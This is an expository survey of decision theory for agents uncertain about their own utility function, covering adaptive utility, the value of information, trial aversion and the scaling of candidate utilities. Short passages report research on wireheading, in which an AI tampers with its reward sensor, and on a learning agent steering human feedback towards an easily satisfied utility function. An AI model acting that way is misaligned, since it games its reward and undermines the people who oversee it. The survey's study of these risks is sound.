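# Agents That Must Learn Their Own Utility Function: Decision Procedures and the Treatment of Value Uncertainty

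## Utility, belief and what it means not to know one's own utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will bring about. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a committee or a computer program. The standard theory gives the agent probabilities, which measure how strongly it believes that the world is one way or another, and a utility function, which scores outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected score. The probabilities may be rough guesses and may change with every new observation, but the theory takes the utility function as known.

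A smaller literature in economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence drops that last assumption. Its agents are uncertain both about facts of the world (empirical uncertainty) and about which utility function is theirs to maximise (value uncertainty), and they learn about both while they act.

### Expected utility and its arbitrary scale

Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, imagines a traveller with an appointment to keep. Walking means arriving a little late whatever the traffic, an outcome with utility −1. The bus arrives early if traffic is light (utility 1) and very late if it is heavy (utility −2). If the traveller thinks heavy and light traffic equally likely, the expected utility of the bus is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. That beats −1, so the traveller should take the bus. Walking becomes the better choice only when the probability of heavy traffic passes two thirds. In general,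 for an act $a$ and possible states of the world $s$,

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(\text{outcome of } a \text{ in } s).$$

An agent's utilities are derived from its preferences. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) sets out these conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences are never circular, small enough changes in probability never reverse a strict preference, and mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change their order. The last condition, known as independence, has drawn most of the criticism. Many people prefer a certain £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000 but also prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000, and no utility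 function fits both choices.

The theorem does not fix the scale of the utilities. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding any constant, which mathematicians call a positive linear transformation, leaves the agent's choices unchanged. If we multiply the traveller's utilities by ten and add thirty, the bus is worth 10 or 40, with an expectation of 25, and walking is worth 20, so the bus still wins. The ratios between differences also stay the same. On either scale, the step from arriving a little late to arriving early is twice the step from arriving very late to arriving a little late. Utility has no natural zero or unit. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that it makes no sense to ask how much utility someone has scored by the end of a life, since one could subtract a million from the total and change nothing else.

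This freedom is harmless for an agent with a single utility function. But an agent that averages over several candidate functions needs to know how a unit of one compares with a unit of another, and the theorem doesn't determine this.

### Histories, policies and environments

An agent that learns has to act more than once, so the theory needs some vocabulary for sequences. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use a version of it that is common in artificial intelligence. A history is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far, $h = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_m o_m$. A policy is a rule that picks the next action after each history, possibly with some randomness. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the latest action. The agent does not know which environment it is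 in. It starts from a prior, a probability for each environment before any evidence, and after a history $h$ it moves to a posterior by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\mu \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid \mu)\,P(\mu)}{P(h)}.$$

Here $P(h \mid \mu)$ is the probability that environment $\mu$ would produce the observations in $h$, given the actions in $h$. The agent's policy no longer appears in the formula, so the agent's choice of actions is not itself evidence about the environment. Similarly, a commuter learns about the traffic from what happens on the bus, not from having decided to take it.

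A utility function can score whole histories, as in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where every history receives a number between 0 and 1, or it can score states of the environment. It is easy to confuse with two quantities from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The first is the reward signal, a number that the agent observes at each step. The second is the "value function", which forecasts that signal and, despite its name, does not determine what is valuable. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) defines it as the expected total future reward, given a history, a policy and an environment.

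The gap between reward and utility is plainest in an example from Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. A chess program receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable program that maximises this signal will try to win. A far more capable one could instead tamper with its own sensor so that it always reads 1, which researchers call wireheading. If the program's utility function attaches 1 to winning positions on the board, tampering gains it nothing, because the position is no better for it. On this view a reward can still be useful, as evidence about which positions have high utility. (Usage varies. What Armstrong and colleagues call a "reward function" maps complete histories to numbers, and so is a utility function in the sense above.)

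### What free evidence is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note on whether an agent should gather evidence before it chooses. He proved that if an observation costs nothing, the expected utility of observing first and choosing afterwards is at least as high as that of choosing at once. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to a published paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a proof by Leonard Savage in 1954. The core of Good's argument is one inequality. Let $e$ range over the possible results of the observation:

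$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e).$$

On the left, the agent looks first and then takes the best act for what it finds, while on the right it must choose one act for all cases. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still take that one act every time.

Suppose Bradley's traveller gets a free traffic report that is right four times in five. After a report of heavy traffic, the bus has an expected utility of −1.4, so the traveller walks, at −1. After a report of light traffic, the traveller takes the bus, at 0.4. The two reports are equally likely, so the average is −0.3, compared with −0.5 without the report. If the report is right only three times in five, the bus is worth −0.8 even after a report of heavy traffic, so the traveller takes it either way and gains nothing from the report. The expected gain is strictly positive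 only when no single act is best under every possible result. Even then, the traveller may do worse in a particular case. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that a tip can mislead, and a traveller who walks because of a false report would have done better without it.

Good's proof assumes that the observation is free and that the agent is sure it will update by Bayes' theorem and then choose by expected utility, with the same basic desires as before. It also assumes that the observation does not change the value of any act in any state of the world. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first read a free summary that reveals the villain. The reader rightly declines because the summary would spoil the novel.

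A subtler condition is that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence is true. Ahmed and Salow describe a glance at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in sixty directions, where the observer can place the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of these are even. The observer therefore becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is, and loses. When the hand is on an even number, the observer becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd and would lose the opposite bet, so an observer who knows this in advance should refuse to look. Some philosophers reject this account of what the observer learns from the glance, and whether Good's proof applies depends on who is right. The proof also requires exact probabilities and utilities. Seamus Bradley and Katie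 Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad* that the result does not generalise to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires.

Suppose the agent assigns probabilities to which utility function is correct, as it does to other uncertain questions. Good's argument then still applies, so the agent never expects to do better by refusing free evidence about its own utility, as long as the argument's conditions hold. These conditions are harder to meet here than in the bus example, because asking people what they want can change what they want, while listening to a traffic report doesn't affect the traffic.

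### Tastes, other people and morality

"Not knowing one's utility function" can describe quite different situations. Houlding, who works on adaptive utility, a theory that treats the utility function as an uncertain quantity, uses a running example about a person's own tastes. A woman at a lunch counter has eaten many apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she cannot taste it before she pays. Houlding argues that such cases are everywhere, since people would have no reason to test-drive a car or accept a free sample if they already knew how much they liked the product.

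A defender of the standard theory can reply to that argument that the woman knows exactly how much she likes sweet, soft food but doesn't know whether bananas are sweet and soft. Her uncertainty is then empirical, and she still knows her utility function. This reply seems hard to rule out for fruit and cars, but it is less convincing when someone has all the relevant facts and still cannot say which outcome is better.

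The unknown preferences may also belong to somebody else. In Everitt and Hutter's model, an artificial agent must learn and maximise the true utility function of its principal, the person it is meant to serve. LessWrong's *Value Learning* describes such an agent, called a value learner, as weighing many possible utility functions by their probability given its history. Tasting the banana does not help this agent, because it has no tastes of its own to discover. Its evidence comes from what the principal does, says or rewards, and any of these can be a poor guide.

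Moral uncertainty is a different kind of uncertainty. Arbital describes a hospital administrator who can move \$100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. Consistency requires the administrator to trade one kind of life against the other at a steady rate, but it doesn't determine the rate. The transfer is right if a child's life counts five times as much as an old person's, and wrong if all lives count equally. The administrator could know every medical fact and exactly which rate feels natural, and still wonder which rate is correct. It is unclear what observation would settle the question, and philosophers disagree about whether it has a correct answer.

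The same notation works for each of these cases, with an unknown value parameter θ that picks out the correct utility function from a set of candidates. The notation does not specify what makes a candidate correct, which matters a good deal for what could count as evidence about θ.

### Discovering a preference and acquiring one

In all these cases the agent is trying to find out something that is already true. Houlding says explicitly that the woman's true preference between apples and bananas is settled before she bites, independently of her wishes, and that only her beliefs about it change. But preferences themselves can also change. A person who loved loud concerts at twenty and avoids them at sixty may have changed taste rather than discovered that the concerts were never any good. In that case, no fixed truth about this person's taste holds at both ages, so a lifetime of evidence has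 nothing to converge on.

Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether people are learning what they like or their tastes are changing. Economists who introduced adaptive utility interpreted fads in consumer goods as people revising their beliefs about what they like. Houlding thinks it more likely that the tastes themselves have changed, in which case a theory of evolving utility fits better. Theories of evolving utility give different advice. In one that Houlding reviews, the agent acts at each stage as if its present preferences will last for ever, then re-evaluates them at the next choice. The agent needs no model of how its preferences will develop, but it risks making commitments that are hard to undo.

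Probability theory offers a partial test of whether an agent is learning its preferences or changing them. Houlding reports an argument by the statistician Michael Goldstein that a coherent agent's present probability for a claim must equal the probability it expects, on average, to have later. If the woman at the counter gives even odds to "I prefer bananas", she cannot also expect to be 80% confident of it, on average, once she has tasted one. This rule does not apply to changes in the preferences themselves. She might be certain that she will prefer bananas in ten years, but that would give her no reason to think she prefers them today. Predictable drift is therefore a sign of something other than learning. However, the test detects only drift in a known direction, so preferences that change at random can pass it.

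### Learning while acting

An agent could also learn its utility function first and act on it later. A designer might let a household robot watch a family for a month, freeze its estimate of what the family wants, and then switch on its motors. Armstrong and colleagues note that learning a utility function and optimising for it are usually separate processes, carried out at different stages. They study the case in which both happen at the same time, over a single continuous "life".

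One advantage of combining them, as Houlding brings out, is that an agent that will choose again can try an unfamiliar option for what it will learn, even if another option looks better on present beliefs. But once the agent's actions affect the evidence it will receive about its utility function, a human's feedback becomes, as Armstrong and colleagues put it, a target of optimisation. An agent that can foresee which answers would leave it with an easily satisfied utility function may have a reason to seek those answers. By contrast, a commuter who wants light traffic gains nothing by believing that the traffic is light. This raises the question of how far an agent can treat "which utility function is correct?" like any other question of fact.

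## The utility function as an unknown quantity

Statisticians handle an unknown quantity, such as the failure rate of a machine, by assigning probabilities to its possible values and revising them by Bayes' theorem as data come in. In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed treating a person's utility function the same way, and they called the result adaptive utility. Few others took it up until 2008, when Houlding worked out its foundations in the thesis that introduced the woman at the lunch counter. *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) covered the same foundations from a Bayesian statistician's standpoint.

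### An average over candidates

Houlding calls the value parameter θ the decision maker's "state of mind". Each value of θ stands for one complete ranking of the available gambles, and $u(r\mid\theta)$ is the utility of a reward $r$ if that ranking is the correct one. The adaptive utility of $r$ is the average of these candidate utilities, weighted by the agent's present beliefs about θ:

$$\bar u(r) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,u(r\mid\theta).$$

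When an act's result is uncertain, the agent must also average over the rewards the act may bring. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier calls this rule of averaging twice "expected expected utility", and he showed that the act it selects depends on how the candidate utility functions are scaled relative to one another.

θ and the state of the world play different parts here. The state of the world determines what the agent gets, while θ determines only how good it is for her. She may still have reason to think that the two are connected. Houlding imagines a customer choosing between two cake shops without knowing what the second one has on sale. If its owner picks between carrot cake and sponge cake at random, the day's cake tells her nothing about herself. If the owner is good at guessing what customers will like, carrot cake on the counter is some evidence that she prefers carrot cake.

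### What the theorem assumes

An agent uncertain which of several utility functions is its own could average them, follow the most probable one, or choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Houlding supports averaging with a theorem. It assumes the four conditions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's result and two more from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, who wanted to cover gambles without agreed odds, such as bets on horses. The first added condition is that if two bets differ only in what they pay when a particular horse wins, the agent must rank the bets as it ranks those two payments. The second is that when a prize depends on both a horse race and a roulette wheel, the order in which they run makes no difference. If an agent accepts all six conditions, then for given beliefs about θ, the adaptive utility function is the only function, apart from changes of zero and unit, that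 ranks acts exactly as the agent does and values a mixture of two acts at the same mixture of their values.

The proof starts with the candidate functions, which exist by the classical theorem. Their average therefore exists too, and it respects mixtures because each candidate does. To show that the function is unique, Houlding treats the utility values as prizes. Buying the banana then becomes a gamble over numbers, say a 40% chance of 1.5 and a 60% chance of 0.5. Applying Anscombe and Aumann's theorem a second time gives a utility function over these numbers. If the candidates already share a scale, this function can return each number unchanged, and its expectation is the adaptive utility.

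Houlding calls candidates "commensurable" if the agent is indifferent between a reward under one value of θ and a suitable gamble over rewards under other values, with the odds determined by the utilities. An agent with such indifferences has in effect already agreed to average. The definition therefore excludes a cautious agent that ranks 1.5 above 1 and 1 above 0.5 on the shared scale but refuses to treat an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 as equal to a certain 1. Nobody can actually offer these gambles, because nobody can hand the woman a banana together with a 70% chance of being a person who loves bananas. Houlding acknowledges that they are hypothetical and leaves it to the decision maker to judge whether the conditions remain reasonable for them.

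The theorem also requires a precise probability for each candidate. Houlding proves it for finitely many candidates and assumes that θ is independent of the state of the world, so the proof does not cover the shop whose owner guesses well.

### One lunch, and the Allais paradox

Suppose an apple is worth 1 to the woman at the counter, and she thinks a banana has a 40% chance of being worth 1.5 to her and a 60% chance of being worth 0.5. The banana's adaptive utility is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, so for a single lunch she should buy the apple. She would do the same if she were certain that a banana was worth 0.9 to her. When beliefs about θ are fixed, adaptive utility is an ordinary utility function, and someone who observes one isolated choice cannot tell whether the agent knows its utility or is unsure of it.

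This creates trouble for one of the theory's original selling points. The pair of choices many people make between £3,000 and £4,000, which no utility function fits, is a version of the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) recount in *Adaptive Utility* that inconsistent choices of this sort led some theorists to models in which utility varies at random. They themselves suggested that such paradoxes arise because the classical theory leaves out how people learn their preferences.

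Houlding rejects this, and arithmetic supports the objection. If receiving nothing has zero utility, preferring a certain £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000 means that $\bar u(3000) > 0.8\,\bar u(4000)$. Dividing both sides by four gives $0.25\,\bar u(3000) > 0.2\,\bar u(4000)$, which rules out the 20% chance of £4,000 that people usually choose in the second question, however many candidates went into the average. The two choices are consistent only if the person's beliefs about θ change between the two questions. As Houlding points out, people would then have to learn about their own preferences merely by being offered a pair of lotteries. Cyert and DeGroot gave a similar example of a house owner who no longer wants to sell at the asking price once somebody offers it. The owner may well have learned something from the offer, but probably about the housing market rather than their own preferences.

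### Three lunches

Now suppose the woman will eat at this counter on three days and will know how much she likes bananas after one taste. If she buys the banana first, she expects 0.9 from it. On each later day she can pick the fruit she likes better, which has an expected value of 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2.

| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple every day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
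| Apple, then banana, then the better fruit | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Banana, then the better fruit twice | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

With the same beliefs about the banana, she should choose it first if she has three lunches to choose, but not if she has only one. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes such a purchase as an investment that yields information.

The value of the first banana includes both the enjoyment of eating it and the information it gives the woman about her taste. If she could never learn her taste, the best she could do after a first banana would be to eat two apples, for a total of 2.9, compared with 3.3 when she can learn. The information is therefore worth 0.4, which, added to 0.9 for enjoyment, makes the first banana worth 1.3. Houlding values the information at 0.3 because the thesis excludes only what she learns from the first banana.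 She can still learn from a second banana the next day, which raises the comparison total to 3.0. At 1.3, the banana is worth 0.3 more than the apple, which is the gain from trying it now rather than eating apples every day. Houlding's figure makes the banana worth 1.2, and the resulting 0.2 advantage over the apple is the gain from trying the banana now rather than waiting a day.

A taste may also mislead, for example if the banana is under-ripe. If the taste is right only seven times in ten, starting with the banana yields 3.021, barely more than three apples, and the information is worth 0.121. (The thesis gives 0.1005, apparently because it uses 2.92 instead of 2.9 for the total without information.) The information is worth more when there are more lunches. In another version of Houlding's example, the banana is worth either 2 or nothing, and one taste again settles which. Over $n$ lunches,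 the woman should try it first whenever her probability that it is worth nothing is below $n/(n+1)$. With at least ten lunches ahead, she should try one even if she is 90% sure that bananas are worthless to her.

Houlding applies the same reasoning to the owner of an unreliable machine who does not know how much its breakdowns will bother her. Over three periods, she loses 1.5 units of utility if she replaces the machine at once, and her expected loss is about 1.54 if she keeps it throughout. The expected loss falls to about 1.4 if she keeps the machine for one period and then replaces it only if that period was worse than she expected. In this example she never observes the exact utility, only whether the experience was a pleasant or an unpleasant surprise, a form of evidence that Cyert and DeGroot suggested.

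The agent finds such a plan by working backwards. It finds the best last choice for every history it might have by then, uses those results to find the best choice before that, and continues until it reaches the present. Each history now includes evidence about θ as well as rewards, and the number of possible histories grows so fast that Houlding calls computation the greatest obstacle to using the theory. The thesis limits its reliability examples to three decisions.

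### When the evidence arrives anyway

In these examples the agent has to choose the unfamiliar option to learn about it. Cyert and DeGroot made the stronger claim that in a two-period problem, expecting to learn about θ changes the best first choice even if the same evidence will arrive whatever the agent does. Houlding thinks this is a mistake. If the woman's doctor will tell her tonight whether she will like bananas, she gains no knowledge by buying one today, so she should choose today's lunch as if no news were coming.

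That is correct for lunches bought one at a time, but not in general. Suppose bananas go on sale only tomorrow, and today she can buy a discounted prepaid card for three apples, worth 3.2. If no news is coming, paying day by day is worth at most 3.1 (an apple, then a banana, then the better fruit), so she should take the card. If the doctor will tell her tonight, paying day by day is worth 1 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 3.4, so she should refuse it. Her choice doesn't affect what she learns, but it does affect whether she can use it. Cyert and DeGroot therefore had a point about first choices that restrict later ones, and Houlding's correction holds where today's choice doesn't change tomorrow's options or their utilities.

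### What information is worth

The value of a piece of evidence is the difference between the two sides of Good's inequality, with adaptive utility in place of expected utility, so it is never negative. For the woman, a free slice of banana before a single lunch has a value of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Houlding also proves that the value of evidence about the state of the world never increases if the evidence arrives later in a series of decisions, because it can then improve fewer choices.

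Uncertainty about utility also changes the value of ordinary facts. It can lower their value, because people who don't know what they want have little use for facts about how to get it, but it doesn't always. Houlding gives an example of each case. Suppose there are two covered plates, one with an apple and one with a banana. The woman thinks either arrangement is equally likely, and the waiter knows which plate holds which fruit.

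In the first example, she is sure that one fruit is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and she assigns probability $p$ to liking the apple. Without the waiter's help, she expects 0.5 from either plate. With it, she can choose the fruit she is more likely to like, which has an expected value of $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. The waiter's information is therefore worth 0.5 if she knows her taste, and nothing if $p = 0.5$, because she then doesn't know which fruit to ask for.

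In the second example, there is a probability $p$ that both fruits are worth 1 to her. Otherwise, the apple is worth 0 and the banana 2. Without the waiter's information, either plate has an expected value of 1. With it, she can identify the banana, which has an expected value of $2-p$, so the information is worth $1-p$. This is zero if she is certain that she likes the two fruits equally, and it rises as $p$ falls, reaching 0.5 at even odds.

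In both cases the information is worth half the difference between the average utilities of the two fruits. More uncertainty about θ can increase or decrease that difference. Houlding concludes that no simple rule connects the amount of value uncertainty with how much factual information is worth. The economist John Gould had reached a similar conclusion about uncertainty over the state of the world.

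### Trial aversion

Houlding and Coolen use the term "trial aversion" for a reluctance to choose things of uncertain utility, by analogy with risk aversion, the reluctance to take fair bets on uncertain outcomes. Some diners stay with dishes they know, for example, while others order a dish because they have never had it. In an example from the thesis, a woman chooses between an apple, which is always worth 1, and a banana, whose worth depends on θ. θ can be 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. She prefers the apple at θ = 1, is indifferent at θ = 2 and prefers the banana at θ = 3. Three different utility functions for the banana fit these preferences, but they lead to different choices when θ is unknown. If the banana is worth θ − 1, its average utility is 1 and she is indifferent. If it is worth $\ln(\theta/2)+1$, the average is 0.9 and she takes the apple. If it is worth $e^{\theta}-e^{2}+1$,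 the average is 3.7 and she takes the banana.

An agent is trial averse towards a reward $r$ if $u(r\mid E[\theta]) > \bar u(r)$, meaning that the reward's utility at the average value of θ is higher than its average utility over the possible values of θ. For a smooth function that increases with θ, this happens when the curve of utility against θ bends downwards. Houlding measures the bend by $-u''/u'$, with derivatives taken in θ. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt used the same expression, with money in place of θ, to measure risk aversion.

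The analogy is imperfect because states of mind, unlike money, usually have no natural unit. Suppose we label each state in the logarithmic case by $\ln\theta$ instead of θ. The woman's beliefs, utilities and choice of the apple stay the same, but her utility is now linear in the label, so she counts as trial neutral under the definition. The measure therefore describes the agent only when θ has a meaningful scale, such as sweetness. It also can't capture a dislike of uncertain utility itself, since an agent that maximises adaptive utility is indifferent between a certain utility of 1 and an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5.

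The idea is more persuasive as a description of behaviour. Houlding suggests that reluctance to try new brands helps explain why companies need marketing, and guesses that people grow more trial averse as they gain experience. The thesis offers no data on this.

### Updating the utility function directly

In adaptive utility, the candidates stay fixed while the probabilities over them move. Tesfatsion (1976), in *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, proposed to leave the probabilities alone and revise the scores of the options instead. A shopkeeper orders a perishable product every week without knowing the demand, and starts with an expected utility $U_1(a)$ for each possible order $a$. Once the week's demand $w$ is in, she adds to each order's score the utility that it would have produced at that demand:

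$$U_{n+1}(a) = U_n(a) + u(w_n\mid a).$$

Replacing the scores with their exponentials turns the sum into a product. After normalisation, the rule has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with utility in place of the likelihood.

Suppose each unit costs £1 and sells for £2, unsold stock spoils, and the shopkeeper expects demand to be 20 units with probability 0.4 and 10 units otherwise. Each order's initial score is its expected profit in pounds, which is 10 for an order of 10 and 8 for an order of 20. If demand turns out to be 20, the first order would have earned £10 and the second £20. Adding these profits brings the scores to 20 and 28, so next week she orders 20. The initial forecast counts only as much as one week's profit, so experience soon outweighs it.

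Tesfatsion offered this as a practical shortcut for problems where profits are easy to calculate but probabilities are vague or unmanageable. It requires the same options and possible events in every period, negligible switching costs, and events that hardly depend on the agent's choices. The utilities for different periods must also share a fixed zero and unit.

Despite the title, the shopkeeper learns nothing about what she values. She knows from the start what any order would earn at any level of demand, and her scores change because she is learning about demand. The rule would not help the woman at the counter, because she doesn't know how much pleasure the banana would have given her yesterday and so cannot credit it with that pleasure. The rule also gives no reason to experiment, since it assumes that the shopkeeper finds out the demand whatever she orders.

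### Choices that reveal learning

Beliefs are usually measured by the bets people accept, but this method fails for beliefs about taste because nobody can settle a bet on whether a person truly likes bananas. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) looks for evidence of these beliefs in ordinary choices. Suppose Alice can commute by bus, which she knows well, or by Uber, which is new to her city. She takes the bus today if she will walk to work from tomorrow on, but tries Uber if she will face the same choice again. This pattern makes sense if she is unsure whether she likes Uber and wants to find out, though an observer who ignored her future choices would conclude that she had reversed her preference.

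Cooke studies preferences over pairs $(c, A)$, where $c$ is what the agent consumes today and $A$ is the menu it will choose from tomorrow. If these preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as if it gave each pair the value

$$W(c,A) = \sum_u \mu(u)\Big[u(c) + \delta \max_{q\in A} E\big[u'(q)\mid u'(c)=u(c)\big]\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's prior over its possible utility functions and $\delta$ is the weight on tomorrow. The conditional expectation represents what the agent learns, because after consuming $c$ it knows $u(c)$ and discards every utility function that gives $c$ a different value. Reversals like Alice's only partly identify the prior, but Cooke shows that choices over a special class of small menus are enough to recover all the utility functions the agent thinks possible.

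In *Learning the Krepsian State* (Piermont, Takeoka and Teper, 2016), the agent learns less from consumption. It has to try two goods before it knows which it prefers, and it learns only their order. Suppose a buyer believes that if she turns out to prefer a PC to a Mac, she will certainly prefer an Android phone to an iPhone, while if she prefers the Mac, she leans towards the iPhone without being sure. After trying both laptops, she should be content with a choice between two bundles, PC with Android and Mac with iPhone. If she would still give something up to choose the phone separately, she must expect information from a source other than the laptops. Piermont, Takeoka and Teper prove that choices among menus of consumption sequences reveal which rankings an agent thinks possible and how it expects to learn.

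These results make taste uncertainty testable, but they don't fully separate it from uncertainty about facts. Alice would behave the same way if she knew exactly how much she valued punctuality and was unsure only whether Uber drivers were punctual.

### Evidence from shops and laboratories

The same ambiguity affects the best-known data. In *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (1996), Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane modelled shoppers who learn about brands from use and from advertising. They applied the model to records of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households in two test markets over three years. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2015), in *Empirical Models of Learning Dynamics*, explain its core. A shopper starts with a normally distributed belief about a brand's quality, with mean $Q_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, and each wash gives a reading of the true quality with noise of variance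 $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. After $N$ washes with average reading $\bar Q$, her estimate is

$$\frac{N\sigma_1^2\,\bar Q + \sigma_\varepsilon^2\,Q_1}{N\sigma_1^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the two variances are equal, her initial belief has the same weight as one wash, so after nine washes its weight is one tenth.

Shoppers in the model dislike uncertain quality, which keeps them with familiar brands, but the information they gain from a trial also draws them towards new ones. *Learning Models* (2013), an earlier survey by the same three economists, credits the 1996 model with accommodating both brand loyalty and the value of information. Erdem and Keane compared a version in which shoppers maximise immediate utility with one in which they also count the future benefit of what they learn. The forward-looking version fitted the detergent data better, but Ching and colleagues call the improvement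 modest and report that looking ahead mattered more in a later study of diapers. A household that buys detergent for years has a lot to gain from one trial, so the arithmetic of the fruit example might have led one to expect a larger effect.

Houlding objects that these shoppers know how much they care about stains and are uncertain only about how well each brand of detergent removes them. The objection is fair, and it limits what can be concluded from the study about value uncertainty. The study is better evidence that people learn from consumption and, to some extent, plan to learn from it.

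Music comes closer to a pure question of taste. Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by consuming in the lab*, had people choose repeatedly between musical styles, either all familiar or all unfamiliar, and recorded their satisfaction after each choice. Participants explored more at the start when the styles were unfamiliar, as expected if they were learning what they liked. But exploration persisted to the end in both groups. The best-fitting model combined learning with satiation and with random exploration that declined over time, so some of the switching does not appear to have been a deliberate attempt to gain information.

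Cyert and DeGroot expected that consumers who keep trying things would usually learn their utility functions with high precision. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017) are less optimistic in *Preference Discovery*. In their theory, people never learn their preferences for some goods, because trying something new means giving up something they already like, and impatient people are less likely to learn. This can happen in the lunch counter example. If the woman gives each day a third of the weight of the day before, a first banana followed by the better fruit is worth 0.9 + 1.2 × (1/3 + 1/9) ≈ 1.43, and three apples are worth about 1.44. She therefore buys the apple, and if she always looks three lunches ahead, she will buy one every day, even if bananas would have been her favourite fruit.

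## Putting candidate utility functions on a common scale

For a single lunch, the woman at the counter should buy the apple, because the banana has an average utility of 0.9 and the apple has a utility of 1. That result depends on a choice of units. The banana is worth 0.5 more than the apple if she turns out to love bananas and 0.5 less if she doesn't. If the gap in the first case were 1 instead, she would still prefer the banana under that candidate utility function and the apple under the other, but the banana would average 1.1, and she should buy it.

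Houlding isolates the problem with two options and two equally likely candidates:

| Option | Under θ₁ | Under θ₂ | Average | Under θ₂, tripled | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| d₂ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Tripling the second function doesn't change any preference under θ₂, but it changes the agent's choice from d₂ to d₁. If the function is multiplied by $k$ instead, d₁ averages $1 + k/2$ and d₂ still averages 2, so the agent chooses d₁ whenever $k$ is greater than 2. Adding a constant to one of the functions does not affect the choice, because it raises every option's average by the same amount. The candidate functions therefore don't need a common zero.

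One remedy is to give every candidate the same spread. If both functions run from 0 to 1, d₁ scores 0 under θ₁ and 1 under θ₂, d₂ scores the reverse, and the two options tie at 0.5. Giving both functions the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, also produces a tie. Either method amounts to setting $k = 2$. With only two options, equal spread makes the agent follow the more probable candidate, however little is at stake under it. The two methods can give different results only when there are three or more options.

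### A shared best and worst outcome

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, asked when averaging over candidate utility functions makes sense. His answer, as Houlding reports it, was extremum equivalence. All candidates must have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, and the agent gives each of these outcomes a utility that does not vary between candidates. A choice is then a two-stage gamble, first over utility functions and then over outcomes, and the ordinary axioms apply to it.

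The condition that all candidates share a best and a worst outcome is easy to meet with money. In one of Houlding's examples, prizes run from 0 to 100 and the agent is unsure how risk averse it is. Its utility for a prize $r$ follows the curve $\log(r+\theta)$, where θ is 10, 20 or 30. All three candidates rank 100 highest and 0 lowest. If the utilities of those two prizes are set to 1 and 0, a prize of 50 has a utility of about 0.75, 0.70 or 0.67, and the agent can average these values.

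The condition fails where preferences reverse. If apples are the best option under one candidate and the worst under another, the candidates share neither extreme. Adding a free holiday and a broken leg to the list of outcomes could give them a shared best and worst, with apples in between. But the agent would still have to assume that the difference in utility between the holiday and the broken leg is the same under every candidate. An agent who is unsure whether she feels things strongly or only mildly has no reason to assume this.

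### Gambles over outcomes and tastes

Houlding drops the shared extremes and compares pairs, each consisting of an outcome and a value of θ. The agent first gives the best pair a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For each remaining candidate, it then finds a gamble between these two pairs that is as good as the best outcome under that candidate, and another that is as good as the worst. These two gambles fix the candidate's scale.

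The thesis applies this to a patient choosing a treatment. Let $t$ measure the speed of recovery and $s$ the mildness of side effects, both between 0 and 1. Under θ₁ only speed matters, so utility is $t$. Under θ₂ both matter equally, so utility has the form $a(0.5s + 0.5t) + b$. The patient regards a perfect treatment under θ₁ as the best pair and the worst possible treatment under θ₁ as the worst pair. A perfect treatment under θ₂ seems to her as good as a 70% chance of the best pair, and the worst treatment under θ₂ as good as a 20% chance. Then $a + b = 0.7$ and $b = 0.2$, so $a = 0.5$. (The thesis prints 0.4 and 0.3, which do not solve its own equations.)

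The value of $a$ can determine which treatment is chosen. For example, a fast cure might have terrible side effects ($s=0$, $t=0.9$) and a slower one might have none ($s=1$, $t=0.6$). If the two candidate utility functions are equally likely and both run from 0 to 1, the slower cure has the higher expected utility, 0.70 to 0.675. On the patient's own scale, the fast cure has the higher expected utility, about 0.66 to 0.60.

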